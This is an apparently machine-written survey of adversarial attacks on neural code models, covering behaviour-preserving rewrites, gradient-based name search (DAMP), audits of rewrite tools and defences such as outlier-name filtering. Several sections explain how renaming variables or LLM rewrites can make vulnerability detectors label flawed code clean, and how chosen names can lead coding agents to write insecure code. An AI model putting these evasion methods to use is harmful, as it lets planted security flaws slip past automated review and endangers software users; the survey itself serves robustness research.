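# Adversarial attacks on code models that leave program behaviour unchanged

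## Code models and the attacks made on them

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Depending on its training, it returns a label (such as whether a function contains a security flaw), a description in English, or more code. Programmers use such models to search code, scan it for flaws, finish half-written functions and, more recently, edit whole repositories. Since 2019, researchers have studied a weakness found in many code models. Rewriting a program without changing what it does, most simply by renaming a variable, can change the model's answer. Searching for such a rewrite is called an adversarial attack, and the model under attack is called the victim model.

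### How a code model reads a program

CodeBERT is a simple example of the mechanism. The model, introduced in *CodeBERT* by Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), has 125 million weights, which is small by present standards. It takes a program as a sequence of tokens: keywords, brackets, operators and names. A tokenizer splits names that are not in the fixed vocabulary into shorter pieces. In an example from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. Each piece has a number that identifies its row in a large table of learned vectors, and that row is the piece's embedding. The model adds a vector for the piece's position and passes the sequence through a stack of Transformer layers, which update each token's vector with information from the others. An extra token at the front of the input represents the whole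 sequence, and a last layer converts its vector into one number per label. These numbers add up to one, and papers call them the model's confidence in each label. The model predicts the label with the highest number.

Training has two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, Feng and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in documented functions from GitHub and had the model predict them. They also had it identify tokens that a simpler model had swapped in. They used 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without. In fine-tuning, researchers add a final layer for one task and continue training on labelled examples, such as about 22,000 C functions marked as flawed or clean.

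A compiler needs a local variable's name only to tell which uses belong together, so `buffer` and `queue` work equally well. In a code model, the two names correspond to different rows of the embedding table, so they are represented by different numbers from the first layer onwards. This information is useful in ordinary code because programmers mostly choose names that describe what things are. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, measured how much names help in finding the Python function that fits an English description. The score was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the right function's position in the search results, averaged over all searches. Replacing function and variable names with placeholders such as `func` and `arg0` lowered CodeBERT's score from 0.869 to 0.507.

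The designers of two later models drew opposite lessons from this. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, pointed out that programmers do not always follow naming conventions, so a name alone is a poor guide to what a variable holds. They added a graph of data flow to the input, with an edge from one variable to another wherever the second gets its value from the first. In `v = max_value - min_value`, edges run from `max_value` and `min_value` to `v`. The input still includes the name tokens, so renaming a variable still changes the model's input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeT5*, set out to use the meaning that developers put into names. One of their pre-training tasks is to say which tokens are identifiers (names that the programmer chose) and to restore them when they are hidden. CodeT5 also has a decoder, which generates text, so it can summarize or generate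 code as well as classify it.

Relying on names is not in itself a mistake, since human readers do it too. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) test how models balance a program's names against its structure when the two disagree. They gave models functions whose names came from an unrelated function, and the answers often drifted towards what the unrelated function does. The effect was smaller on a control task, inferring a variable's type, when nearby code settled the answer without the name. A model that weighs its evidence should behave roughly this way, but the models did so only on the control task.

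Shen and colleagues tested both small and large models. They fine-tuned the small ones, CodeBERT and its relatives, for each task. They gave the large language models, including GPT-4o-mini and the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the task as an instruction in a prompt, with no further training. These large models all date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind today's best. A large language model replies in free text rather than choosing from a fixed set of labels, and often the user gets no confidence score. This matters to an attacker because most of the search methods try different names and track how the model's confidence in the right answer falls.

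### Four tasks and their data

Defect detection is the task of deciding whether a function contains a flaw; many papers call it vulnerability detection or prediction. The usual data set is Devign, which Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) built from commits (recorded code changes) whose messages contained security-related words. They judged by hand which commits repaired a vulnerability, and took the function as it was before the repair as a flawed example. The labelling took about 600 hours. The version in CodeXGLUE has 27,318 C functions from the machine emulator QEMU and the video library FFmpeg.

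The task is hard, and the models do poorly on it. After fine-tuning by Yang and colleagues, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT each classified about 64% of the Devign test functions correctly. By Zhou and colleagues' counts, about 55% of the functions in the two projects are clean, so a program that always answered "clean" would not be far behind. A high rate of successful attacks on a Devign model is therefore partly due to the model's low confidence before the attack.

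Clone detection is the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The standard dataset, BigCloneBench, contains more than six million matching pairs of Java methods and 260,000 non-matching pairs, all drawn from ten kinds of functionality. Attack papers tend to use a much smaller, balanced sample. For example, Yang and colleagues trained on 90,102 examples and tested on 4,000. The same two models reached about 97% accuracy on this task, so an attack has more reliable predictions to overturn.

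In code summarization, the model writes a short English description of a function. The data come from CodeSearchNet, for which Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, paired about two million functions in six languages with the first paragraph of their documentation. They acknowledge that some comments are out of date, and that code and comments tend to share vocabulary because the same person often wrote both at the same time. A model trained on such pairs is therefore likely to take words for its summary from the names in the code.

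Code generation models write a program from an English description. For this task, CodeXGLUE uses CONCODE, which has 100,000 Java training examples. Robustness studies have more often used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems with tests that check whether the generated code works. The *ReCode* benchmark (2022) changes the prompts of these problems in more than 30 ways, including changes to the wording of the description, function names and code layout. Human raters confirmed that over 90% of the changed prompts kept their meaning.

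### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f for the victim model, x for a program and y for the correct answer. A program x′ is an adversarial example if

- f(x) = y, so the model answered correctly on the original;
- x′ parses, and behaves as x does when run;
- f(x′) ≠ y.

In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) state the same conditions for classifiers. They take "behaves as x does" to mean that both programs have the same functionality and give the same results on the same input. Checking this is itself a problem. Code summarization and code generation have no single right answer, so researchers studying these tasks also need a rule for when an output has become wrong.

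The condition f(x) = y is easy to omit by accident. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial test case as a rewrite with f(x′) ≠ f(x), which taken literally would also include a renaming that corrects the model's mistake.

Yang and colleagues give an example short enough to read at a glance. Their victim was a defect detector built on CodeBERT, and it classified this C function correctly:

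```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

Their attack, ALERT, renamed the parameter, and the detector's answer flipped:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue)
{
    return queue->offset == 0;
}
```

The parameter's name is local to the function, and callers pass the argument by position, so no code elsewhere can depend on the name. The function still returns true exactly when the offset is zero, and the word "buffer" still appears in its name and in the parameter's type. Any flaw in the original is still there, and the renaming adds no new ones. An older attack, MHM, also flipped the answer on this function, with the new name `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Hardly any programmer would have chosen that name, whereas `queue` is plausible.

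The idea of an adversarial example came from image recognition, where a numerical limit defines which changes are permitted. The attacker may change each pixel value of an image x by at most ε, and when ε is small, a person sees the same picture in the altered image x′. This kind of limit doesn't suit programs, because every edit is visible and a name such as `buffer` can't be moved slightly towards `queue`. Attacks on code models therefore require the program's behaviour to stay the same, which serves the same purpose of ensuring that the right answer for x is still right for x′.

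The requirement that a program's behaviour stay unchanged is very strict about which edits are allowed, since changing a token at random will probably produce a program that does not parse. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) gives this as the reason attacks typically change only names that the programmer chose, and change each one everywhere it occurs. But the requirement does not limit the amount of change. An attacker could rename every variable to gibberish and add a thousand lines of dead code (statements that never run or whose result is never used) and still satisfy it. Researchers therefore add their own limits. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, allowed themselves one renamed variable or one unused declaration per program, while Yang and colleagues required the new name to look natural to a programmer.

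### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can use them to compute how changes to the input affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit programs and see the output, and each submission is called a query. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual black-box assumptions in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. The attacker sees the model's confidence for every label, but not its weights, gradients or training data, and may use any public tool, including large language models, to generate rewrites.

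Yang and colleagues criticise white-box attacks because deployed models usually sit behind a remote interface. Yefet and colleagues weaken this objection by noting that an attacker can train an imitation on the victim model's answers, attack the imitation, and use the results against the victim. Black-box papers also assume, generously, that the search has access to the correct label y. Duan and colleagues say their aim is controlled testing more than evasion of a live service. For defect detection, assuming access to the label seems fair, since someone who has planted a flaw knows it is there.

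Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. Yefet and colleagues attacked a Java method that sorts an array, which the model code2vec correctly named `sort` with 98.54% confidence. When the target was `contains`, renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` made the model predict it with 99.97% confidence. When the target was `escape`, they only added an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, and the model predicted the target with 100% confidence. The distinction disappears for a defect detector with two labels, because only one wrong answer is possible.

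Researchers use this shared method for two rather different purposes. One is to simulate an enemy. Du and colleagues describe an attacker who keeps a vulnerability in the code and renames variables until the detector labels the code safe, and Yefet and colleagues suggest that a developer could draw users to a library by making a code search engine rank it too highly. The other purpose is to test the model on variation that programmers produce anyway. Wen and colleagues point out that naming habits differ between teams and cultures, and that a model that works for only one convention works badly for programmers who use others. In their example, renaming `count` to `nil` made a model mistake a solution to one contest problem for a solution to another.

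These purposes require different evidence. Against an attacker, the worst case matters, so a search through thousands of names is a fair test. The same search is weak evidence about everyday performance, because it may find a name that no team would ever pick. The success rate of random or plausible renaming is a better measure of ordinary use, and it is usually a good deal lower.

### From 2019 to 2026

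The early attack by Yefet and colleagues used gradients and targeted models older than CodeBERT. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues published MHM, a black-box search that proposes random names and accepts or rejects them according to the target model's output. Du and colleagues count twelve attacks published between 2020 and 2022, most of them black-box. ALERT, published in 2022, was the first attack on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Small fine-tuned models have remained the standard targets. In September 2026 Duan and colleagues still used CodeBERT, CodeGPT (a small model that generates code) and CodeT5. Research has also turned to large language models. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that hiding names badly damaged these models' summaries and also made them worse at predicting what a program outputs, a task for which names should be irrelevant. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) used renamed identifiers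 to mislead code search, including searches of whole repositories by large language models. *NameTrap* (October 2026) reported that variable names chosen to suggest insecure code led six coding agents to write vulnerabilities considerably more often than random renaming did.

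## Checking that a rewritten program still does the same thing

An adversarial example counts only if the rewritten program behaves the same as the original. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, defines this to mean that on every possible input, the two programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same effects on the outside world, and either both halt or both run forever. Researchers can't test every input, so they rely on a rewriting rule that should preserve behaviour, a check of the result, or both.

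### Common rewrites and when they are safe

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 28 papers that use rewrites meant to preserve behaviour and counted 94 kinds. Renaming variables is the most common, used in 25 of the 28 papers. Twelve papers add dead code, nine turn for loops into while loops, and five add print statements. Each kind preserves behaviour only under a condition, which often takes longer to describe than the rewrite itself.

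| Rewrite | It preserves behaviour if |
|---|---|
| Rename a local variable or parameter | every use of that variable changes and nothing else does; the new name has no other meaning wherever the variable is in use; no code looks the variable up by its name |
| Insert dead code | the new statements never run, or they run without side effects and cannot fail; their names hide no existing name; the program does not inspect its own structure |
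| Turn a for loop into a while loop | the update step runs before every new pass, including after `continue`; the loop variable is visible in the same places and has the same value afterwards |
| Swap two neighbouring statements | neither writes anything the other reads or writes; neither can return or throw; at most one does input or output |
| Negate a condition and exchange the branches | the negation covers the whole condition, and a chain of `else if` moves as one piece |
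| Turn a comparison round (`a < b` to `b > a`) | evaluating one side does not affect the other, and the type defines both operators consistently |
| Add a log or print statement | the output is not part of what the program is for; building the message has no side effects and cannot fail |
| Wrap code in try/catch | the handler rethrows the same exception; later code needs no variable declared inside the block |

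### How they go wrong

Renaming looks like the safest of these. In the following C code, `limit` is a global variable and `max` a local one:

```c
int limit = 10;

int clamp(int n) {
    int max = 5;
    return n > limit ? max : n;
}
```

If an attack renames `max` to `limit`, the local variable hides the global one, and both uses of `limit` in the last line have the value 5. The program still compiles without an error, but `clamp(7)` now returns 5 instead of 7.

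A renaming tool can change struct fields by mistake if it replaces every matching word instead of only the intended variable. Suppose a function has a parameter `len`, and its body is `return b->len - len;`. Renaming the parameter to `size` should give `b->len - size`, because C keeps field names separate from variable names. Replacing every `len` gives `b->size - size` instead. The compiler rejects this if the struct has no field called `size`, but otherwise the function silently reads the wrong field.

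In Python a parameter's name can matter to code elsewhere, which was not so for the C function `buffer_empty`.

```python
def greet(user):
    return "Hello {user}".format(**locals())

greet(user="Ada")
```

Renaming a Python function's parameter from `user` to `guest` breaks any call that passes the argument by name. Even if the call is corrected, the function still fails if it uses a string to look up a local variable called `user`. To avoid such failures, Mahmud and colleagues' renamer skips parameters, loop variables, anything assigned more than once, and many other cases. Their dead-code insertion also needs exceptions, because some Python classes, such as enumerations, examine their own members, so adding an unused method can change what the class does.

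Loops fail in a different way. Here is a C loop that adds up the non-negative elements of an array, followed by a naive translation:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    total += a[i];
}

int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

Rewriting a for loop as a while loop can change a program's behaviour if the loop body contains `continue`. In the for loop, `continue` jumps to `i++`, but in a while loop with `i++` at the end of the body, it skips the increment. If the loop uses `continue` to skip negative elements, the first one makes the program run forever. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) describes a rule for this conversion that leaves the loop body unchanged and adds the increment inside it. The rule is sound for bodies without `continue`.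 Mahmud and colleagues avoid the problem by fetching the next element at the top of the loop, where `continue` cannot skip it.

Adding output or error handling changes behaviour more openly.

```python
n = int(input())
print("read", n)    # added
print(n * 2)
```

A contest judge compares everything the program prints, so this correct solution is now wrong. A try/catch block does its damage when something fails:

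```java
int parse(String s) {
    try {
        return Integer.parseInt(s);
    } catch (Exception e) {
        return 0;
    }
}
```

Without the added block, bad input raised an exception that the caller could handle, but with it the caller gets a zero that looks like a real number. Mahmud and colleagues' version is safe because it catches the exception and immediately raises it again.

Some suites that researchers describe as behaviour-preserving include rewrites that can change what a program does. One attack compared by Du and colleagues applies eight kinds of rewrite, including random log statements and random try-catch blocks, and they describe all eight as preserving the program's semantics. The eight-rewrite suite of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which is also used in work on adversarial training, has both. *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*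 (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2022) replaces print statements with `pass`, which does nothing. It also lists `x < y` becoming `!(y >= x)`, which reverses the comparison because `!(y >= x)` means `x > y`. This may be a mistake in the table and not in their code. The correct form is `!(x >= y)`, but even that gives a different result from `x < y` when either value is the floating-point "not a number", because `x < y` and `x >= y` are then both false.

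How much a change in behaviour matters depends on the task. Adding a log line changes what a program prints but does not repair a buffer overflow, so a defect detector should still flag the function. A model asked to predict the program's output, however, should change its answer.

### Parsers, compilers, tests and proofs

The weakest check is to parse the code, which shows only that its syntax is valid. Every broken example above passes. A compiler for a language like C or Java also rejects undeclared names and mismatched types, so it catches the missing struct field but not the captured variable or the endless loop. Python catches far fewer of these errors before the program runs, because it looks up names only at run time.

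Many attack papers check only that the rewritten program parses or compiles. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) defines the "valid rate" of an attack as the share of its adversarial examples that compile. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tests its variants with a parser and, in most cases, the compiler gcc. Its title describes the rewrites accordingly, which is more careful than calling them semantics-preserving.

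Tests can check whether a rewritten program behaves like the original. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) counts a rewrite of an MBPP program as behaviour-preserving only if it passes all the program's tests within a time limit, which keeps endless loops from hanging the check. It counts a deliberate alteration as behaviour-changing only if at least one test fails. The tests for eight of the 420 programs would have missed changes that affect only edge cases, so *SCRBench* adds an extra assertion for these. Mahmud and colleagues tested their 14 kinds of rewrite on three large Python projects with between 10,060 and 19,917 tests each. They applied one kind at a time at every eligible place, and no test's outcome changed. They point out that this is evidence only about the code the tests run.

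Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how much tests miss. They had six large language models speed up or simplify Python programs, ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs, and called the pair non-equivalent if any output differed. Of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites they found, 202 passed every test that came with the data set. Having more tests did not help, as the tests in APPS (about 21 per problem) missed slightly more than those in MBPP (three per problem). Generated inputs can miss differences too. If two programs differ on only one integer in four billion, a couple of thousand inputs will probably not include it.

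Only a proof covers every input, and no algorithm can supply one for every pair of programs. The reason is short. Take any program `P` and write two functions:

```python
def a():
    run(P)
    return 0

def b():
    return 0
```

Apart from anything `P` prints, `a` and `b` do the same thing if and only if `P` halts. A checker that could always decide whether two functions are equivalent could therefore decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) cites Rice's more general 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

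Program equivalence is undecidable in general, but particular pairs of programs can still be proved equivalent, and renamings are easy. Practical checkers reject hard cases. The checker in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) answers "not equivalent" whenever its facts about the code are too imprecise, even if the programs do match. This avoids accepting rewrites that change behaviour, but it skews the sample of accepted ones. For one class of rewrites in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), 50 of 122 candidates were certified. Nearly all the rejected candidates (98.6%) were recursive, compared with 14% of the certified ones, so an experiment restricted to certified rewrites would contain little recursion.

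It takes less work to prove or carefully check a rewrite rule once, then apply it mechanically wherever its conditions hold. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) does this for programs built from visual blocks. Its checker accepted at least one rewrite in 283 of 300 projects, and when the conditions were removed, it accepted unsound ones. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a language model chooses which rule to apply and where, and fixed code makes the change. Because the model writes no code, it cannot add new behaviour.

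Language models vary widely in how well they judge whether two programs behave the same. The five that Saghatchian and colleagues tested were right on between 55% and 99.7% of pairs. The weakest, GPT-4.1-nano, called most pairs different and recognised only 12% of the equivalent ones. The best score is high, but it comes from short programs and nine known kinds of change. A model can also answer correctly without finding the difference. Mistral-Small-24B scored 94.7% on the yes-or-no question, but when two programs did differ, it identified the change responsible only 54% of the time. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) traces many wrong verdicts on C and Java to the side effects of `++` and `--`, and others to expressions that can be shown to be equal only through algebra.

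For defect detection, the stronger checks are often impractical. Data sets such as Devign contain single functions cut out of large projects. For example, `buffer_empty` does not compile without the definition of `Buffer`, and it comes with no tests. Restoring the surrounding project means finding the right version, libraries and build settings for each of thousands of functions. For this reason, *Beyond True or False* (2026) uses Juliet, a collection of self-contained artificial examples that g++ can compile, instead of rewriting real vulnerabilities. Contest programs avoid the problem because each is complete and has tests, but security flaws usually matter in other kinds of software.

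### Audits of published rewrites

Hort and colleagues wanted to use other people's rewrites but ended up checking whether they preserved behaviour. Of the 28 papers, 19 shared code, and four of those offered several rewrites that work on C, which gave 39 rewriting rules. The researchers ran the rules on Devign functions and read up to 20 results for each, stopping early if they found a mistake. They concluded that 23 of the 39 rules changed what the code does, including every rule from NatGen, a widely used package.

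Of the 39 rules, 23 failed the audit, meaning that the researchers found at least one wrong result among those they read. The share of wrongly rewritten programs could be much lower. Hort and colleagues were also using some rules outside their original setting. One package, which disguises who wrote a file, needs a whole file as input, but Devign has only single functions. Other failures would be errors in any setting. A renamer from RoPGen, a package for studying authorship, missed variables used in embedded assembly code. Another rule moved the declaration of `i` into the header of one loop, so `i` was undeclared in a second loop that used it.

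The 16 rules that passed still changed the predictions of two defect detectors in 49% of cases, so faulty rewrites alone do not explain why such models are unstable. But the audit casts doubt on the exact success rates in papers that reuse these packages without checking them. Maveli and colleagues also used NatGen to build their behaviour-preserving pairs, but on Python programs that come with unit tests.

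The rules in *NatGVD* (2025) are more cautious. They restructure C functions but skip any place that looks unsafe. For example, they leave `f() < x` alone because `f` might change `x`. The tool also skips any function that the Clang compiler cannot parse.

Language models sometimes change what a program does when they rewrite it. In Dristi and Dwyer's study, the share of rewrites that changed the program's output ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, an older open model. The researchers asked for faster or simpler code, which can lead to deeper changes than renaming does. They also excluded 830 of the 4,368 rewrites because these timed out or did not compile, so a rewrite that never finished running would not have counted as a failure.

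Hooda and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent new kinds of rewrite and write programs to carry them out, then used unit tests to check the results on 1,000 Python programs. Its variable renamer changed 760 of the programs in ways that still passed the tests, compared with 989 for an existing hand-written renamer. Nearly every program has a variable to rename, so the generated renamer must have failed or done nothing on more than 200. Part of the reason may be the selection method, which picks from 20 versions of each tool by multiplying correctness by how far the rewrite misleads the model under attack. A version that breaks more programs can therefore be chosen if it misleads the model enough.

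Attack searches have a similar bias. They try many rewrites and keep the one that flips the answer. If broken programs flip the answer more often than sound ones, the successes will contain more broken programs than a random sample would, so they are the best place to look for mistakes. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) checked its successes most closely. The attack used Claude Opus 4.7 to rewrite JavaScript code and targeted CodeQL, a conventional analyser that follows untrusted data through code by fixed rules. One author read all 514 valid rewrites, and a second rechecked all 70 that CodeQL no longer flagged and a random tenth of the rest.

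If a rewrite called a library that the file had not imported, Cao and colleagues added the import and ran CodeQL again, so that broken code would not count as a successful rewrite. All 514 rewrites kept the flaw. This is a far better result than Dristi and Dwyer's, but Cao and colleagues used a newer model, explicitly told it to preserve the flaw, and applied a narrower standard. They required only that the vulnerable path survive, so the rest of the function could change slightly.

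### When the behaviour stays but the label changes

For defect detection, a rewrite should preserve the label, so a flawed function should still be flawed afterwards. If the two programs behave identically on every input, including hostile ones, the flaw is still there, but tests rarely include hostile inputs. In two of the papers in Hort and colleagues' collection, the rewrites add checks on a function's parameters. Such a check does nothing on ordinary inputs, so the tests pass, but it may fix the flaw. A detector that then labels the function "clean" would be correct, but the attack would count it as fooled.

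A rewrite can also introduce a flaw. For example, turning a sound for loop into a faulty while loop lets an attacker hang the program. If a detector then changes its verdict from clean to flawed, it has detected a real defect.

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) assumes that a vulnerable or repaired function keeps its status, because the paper's seven kinds of rewrite follow the original logic. Other papers check the flaw directly. In *Beyond True or False*, two authors marked the lines that cause each flaw and kept every rewrite away from them. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* reruns a working exploit after each change while developing its rules, which is stronger evidence but requires an exploit. Cao and colleagues traced the data by hand. In one of their cases, the original joins a request parameter to a shell command with `+`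 and the rewrite assembles the same string from an array, so both versions run whatever the attacker sends.

None of these checks helps if the original label was wrong. *NatGVD* uses an example from Devign, a function that fills an audio buffer from a table, and describes it as vulnerable if the parameter `y` has an incorrect value. Whether that can happen depends on the callers, which the data set leaves out. An attack starts from functions where the victim model's prediction matches the label. If a clean function is wrongly labelled as flawed, the model's initial prediction is wrong, and a rewrite that corrects it counts as a successful attack. Cao and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only flaws that human annotators and CodeQL both located in matching places, which left 173 of 259. The other 86 may well be real flaws that CodeQL misses.

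## Finding names with the model's gradients

Even when an attacker knows which renamings are safe, there are far too many to try. A code model's vocabulary can contain tens of thousands of names, and testing them all would take one run of the model per name for each variable. Yefet and colleagues developed DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs) for attackers who have the model's weights. It uses a single gradient calculation to estimate roughly how each name in the vocabulary would affect the model's prediction.

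### One gradient step

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model puts little confidence in the right answer. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and training moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. DAMP keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the input instead.

A name normally enters the model as a row number in the embedding table, and a row number has no useful gradient because there is no row 41.3. Yefet and colleagues therefore write the name as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every name in the vocabulary: 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. Multiplying this list by the embedding table picks out the same row as before, and a multiplication does have a gradient. Let v̄ be the one-hot vector, J the loss, θ the weights, c the program and η the step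 size. To push the model towards a wrong label y_bad, DAMP computes

```
v′ = v̄ − η · ∇J(θ, c, y_bad)
```

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to v̄. This lowers the loss that the model would have if y_bad were the right answer. In an untargeted attack, DAMP moves away from the right label y by raising its loss:

```
v′ = v̄ + η · ∇J(θ, c, y)
```

The result v′ is a list of fractions and negative numbers that matches no real name. DAMP takes the name with the largest entry, renames the variable everywhere, and runs the model to see whether its answer has changed. If it hasn't, DAMP calculates the gradient at the new name and takes another step. The attacker sets a depth (how many steps to take) and a width (how many of the top names to try at each step). Against code2vec, Yefet and colleagues set both to 2, and each search took a few seconds at most.

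*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) used a similar one-hot calculation earlier to attack text classifiers. It estimated the effect of replacing one letter with another by subtracting the old letter's gradient entry from the new letter's. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item changed the classifier's prediction from "World" to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

Renaming a variable can affect the model's output more than changing a letter, because every occurrence of the variable changes at once. In the Java sorting method from the first section, `array` occurs nine times. All nine positions share a single one-hot vector, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those positions, and small effects at each position can add up.

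The same step works on dead code. The attacker declares an unused variable with a random name, and DAMP then renames it, which is how it found `upperhexdigits`. Yefet and colleagues put the declaration at the end of the method, and early trials suggested that other places work about as well. The rest of the code stays the same, but the new name occurs only once, so it usually influences the model less.

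### A worked example with five names

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five names and labels a method either `sort` or `contains`. Each name has an embedding of two numbers, (a, b). The model computes m = −5 + 4·min(a, 1) + b, and its confidence in `contains` is 1/(1 + e^−m). The method's variable is `array`, with embedding (0, 0), so m is −5 and the model predicts `sort` with 99.3% confidence. The attacker wants the model to predict `contains`. The loss for that label is ln(1 + e^−m), which is 5.01 here.

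At `array`, a small increase in a raises m four times as much, and an increase in b raises m by the same amount. The loss falls by 0.993 for each unit of m. The gradient entry for a name with embedding (a, b) is therefore −0.993 × (4a + b). With a step size of 1, the calculation gives:

| Name | Embedding | Gradient entry | Entry in v′ | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `array` | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
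| `ttypes` | (3, 0) | −11.92 | 11.92 | −6.91 | 1.31 |
| `items` | (1, 6) | −9.93 | 9.93 | −4.93 | 0.01 |
| `data` | (0.5, 1) | −2.98 | 2.98 | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| `count` | (−1, 2) | 1.99 | −1.99 | 6.99 | 7.00 |

The largest entry belongs to `ttypes`, so DAMP tries it first. That name raises the model's confidence in `contains` only to 27%, and the attack fails. The name `items` would have raised it to 99.3%.

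The estimate went wrong because the gradient gives the slope at `array`, whereas a renaming jumps to another name. In this model, raising a beyond 1 has no effect, but the gradient at `array` does not reflect this. The estimated losses for `ttypes` and `items` are negative, which is impossible for this loss. The estimate is close for `data`, which is a shorter jump from `array`.

The search settings make up for some of this error. With a width of 2, DAMP also tries `items` and succeeds. With a depth of 2, it calculates a new gradient at `ttypes`, where only b still matters, and `items` now ranks first. The step size also matters because the current name starts with an entry of 1. With a step size of 0.05, that entry would still be the largest and the name would not change.

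### How often DAMP succeeded

Yefet and colleagues attacked three models, each only on examples it had answered correctly. Code2vec predicts a Java method's name from its body, with about 200,000 possible labels. GGNN and GNN-FiLM are graph neural networks that take a C# program as a graph and fill in a missing variable from a handful of candidates of the right type. In this second task, DAMP could rename only a variable that was neither the right answer nor the wrong answer the attack was aiming for. Because GGNN and GNN-FiLM represent names by their characters, DAMP searched over characters and produced names like `scsqbhj`.

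| Victim model and rewrite | Untargeted, DAMP | Untargeted, random names | Targeted, DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, renamed variable | 94% | 66% | 17–90%, depending on the label |
| code2vec, unused variable | 78% | 45% | 2–77%, depending on the label |
| GGNN, renamed variable | 42% | 4% | 31% |
| GNN-FiLM, renamed variable | 16% | 4% | 12% |

The highest targeted success rate, about 90%, is for a single label, `mergeFrom`. Across the ten labels that Yefet and colleagues drew at random from the common ones, renaming succeeded 39% of the time on average. For four of the ten, a method without gradients did better. It counts which variable names appear with each label in the training data and uses the most distinctive one. This result and the 66% success rate for random names suggest that code2vec is easy to attack, and that much of its weakness comes from a simple association between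 names and labels. Gradients helped more, in relative terms, against the graph networks, where random names hardly ever worked.

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, used a version of DAMP's step against two other models that predict method names and found a much smaller effect. One of them, seq2seq, had an F1 score of 37.8, which measures how well the predicted words match the right ones. Renaming one local variable using the gradient lowered the score by 2.2 points, while renaming at random lowered it by 0.3. The test set included functions that the model already got wrong, so these figures are not directly comparable with DAMP's, but they are a reason not to treat 94% as typical.

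### Filtering out names that don't belong

Names such as `ttypes` look out of place in a sorting method, and Yefet and colleagues based a defence on this. Their filter measures the distance between each variable's embedding and the average embedding of all the other identifiers and literals in the code. If the most distant variable is more than 2.7 away, the filter replaces its name with an "unknown" token before the code reaches the model, which needs no retraining.

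The filter reduced the success rate of untargeted renaming against code2vec from 94% to 26%, and that of the unused-variable attack from about 78% to 3%. It also lowered F1 on ordinary code by about two points. Hiding every variable name stops both attacks completely but lowers F1 by 20 points, or about 10 if the model is retrained without names. A lower distance threshold would stop more attacks but damage more ordinary predictions. The filter's effect also varied by target label. For `load`, it only reduced the success rate of renaming from 44% to 40%.

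Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the model but not the filter. An attacker who knew the filter's rule could skip every candidate name too far from the average, using one distance calculation per candidate, and the search would then return only names that pass. The 26% figure therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the defence.

### Choosing the place as well as the name

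An attacker also has to decide which variable to rename, or where to add a statement. Ramakrishnan and colleagues picked the place at random and used the gradient only to fill it. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, used gradients to choose both the place and what to put there. In one of their examples, a Python method called `__call__`, random selection picked the variable `key`, and renaming it to `save` did not change the model's prediction. Their attack renamed the parameter `a` to `datetime`, which changed the prediction from `call` to `create`.

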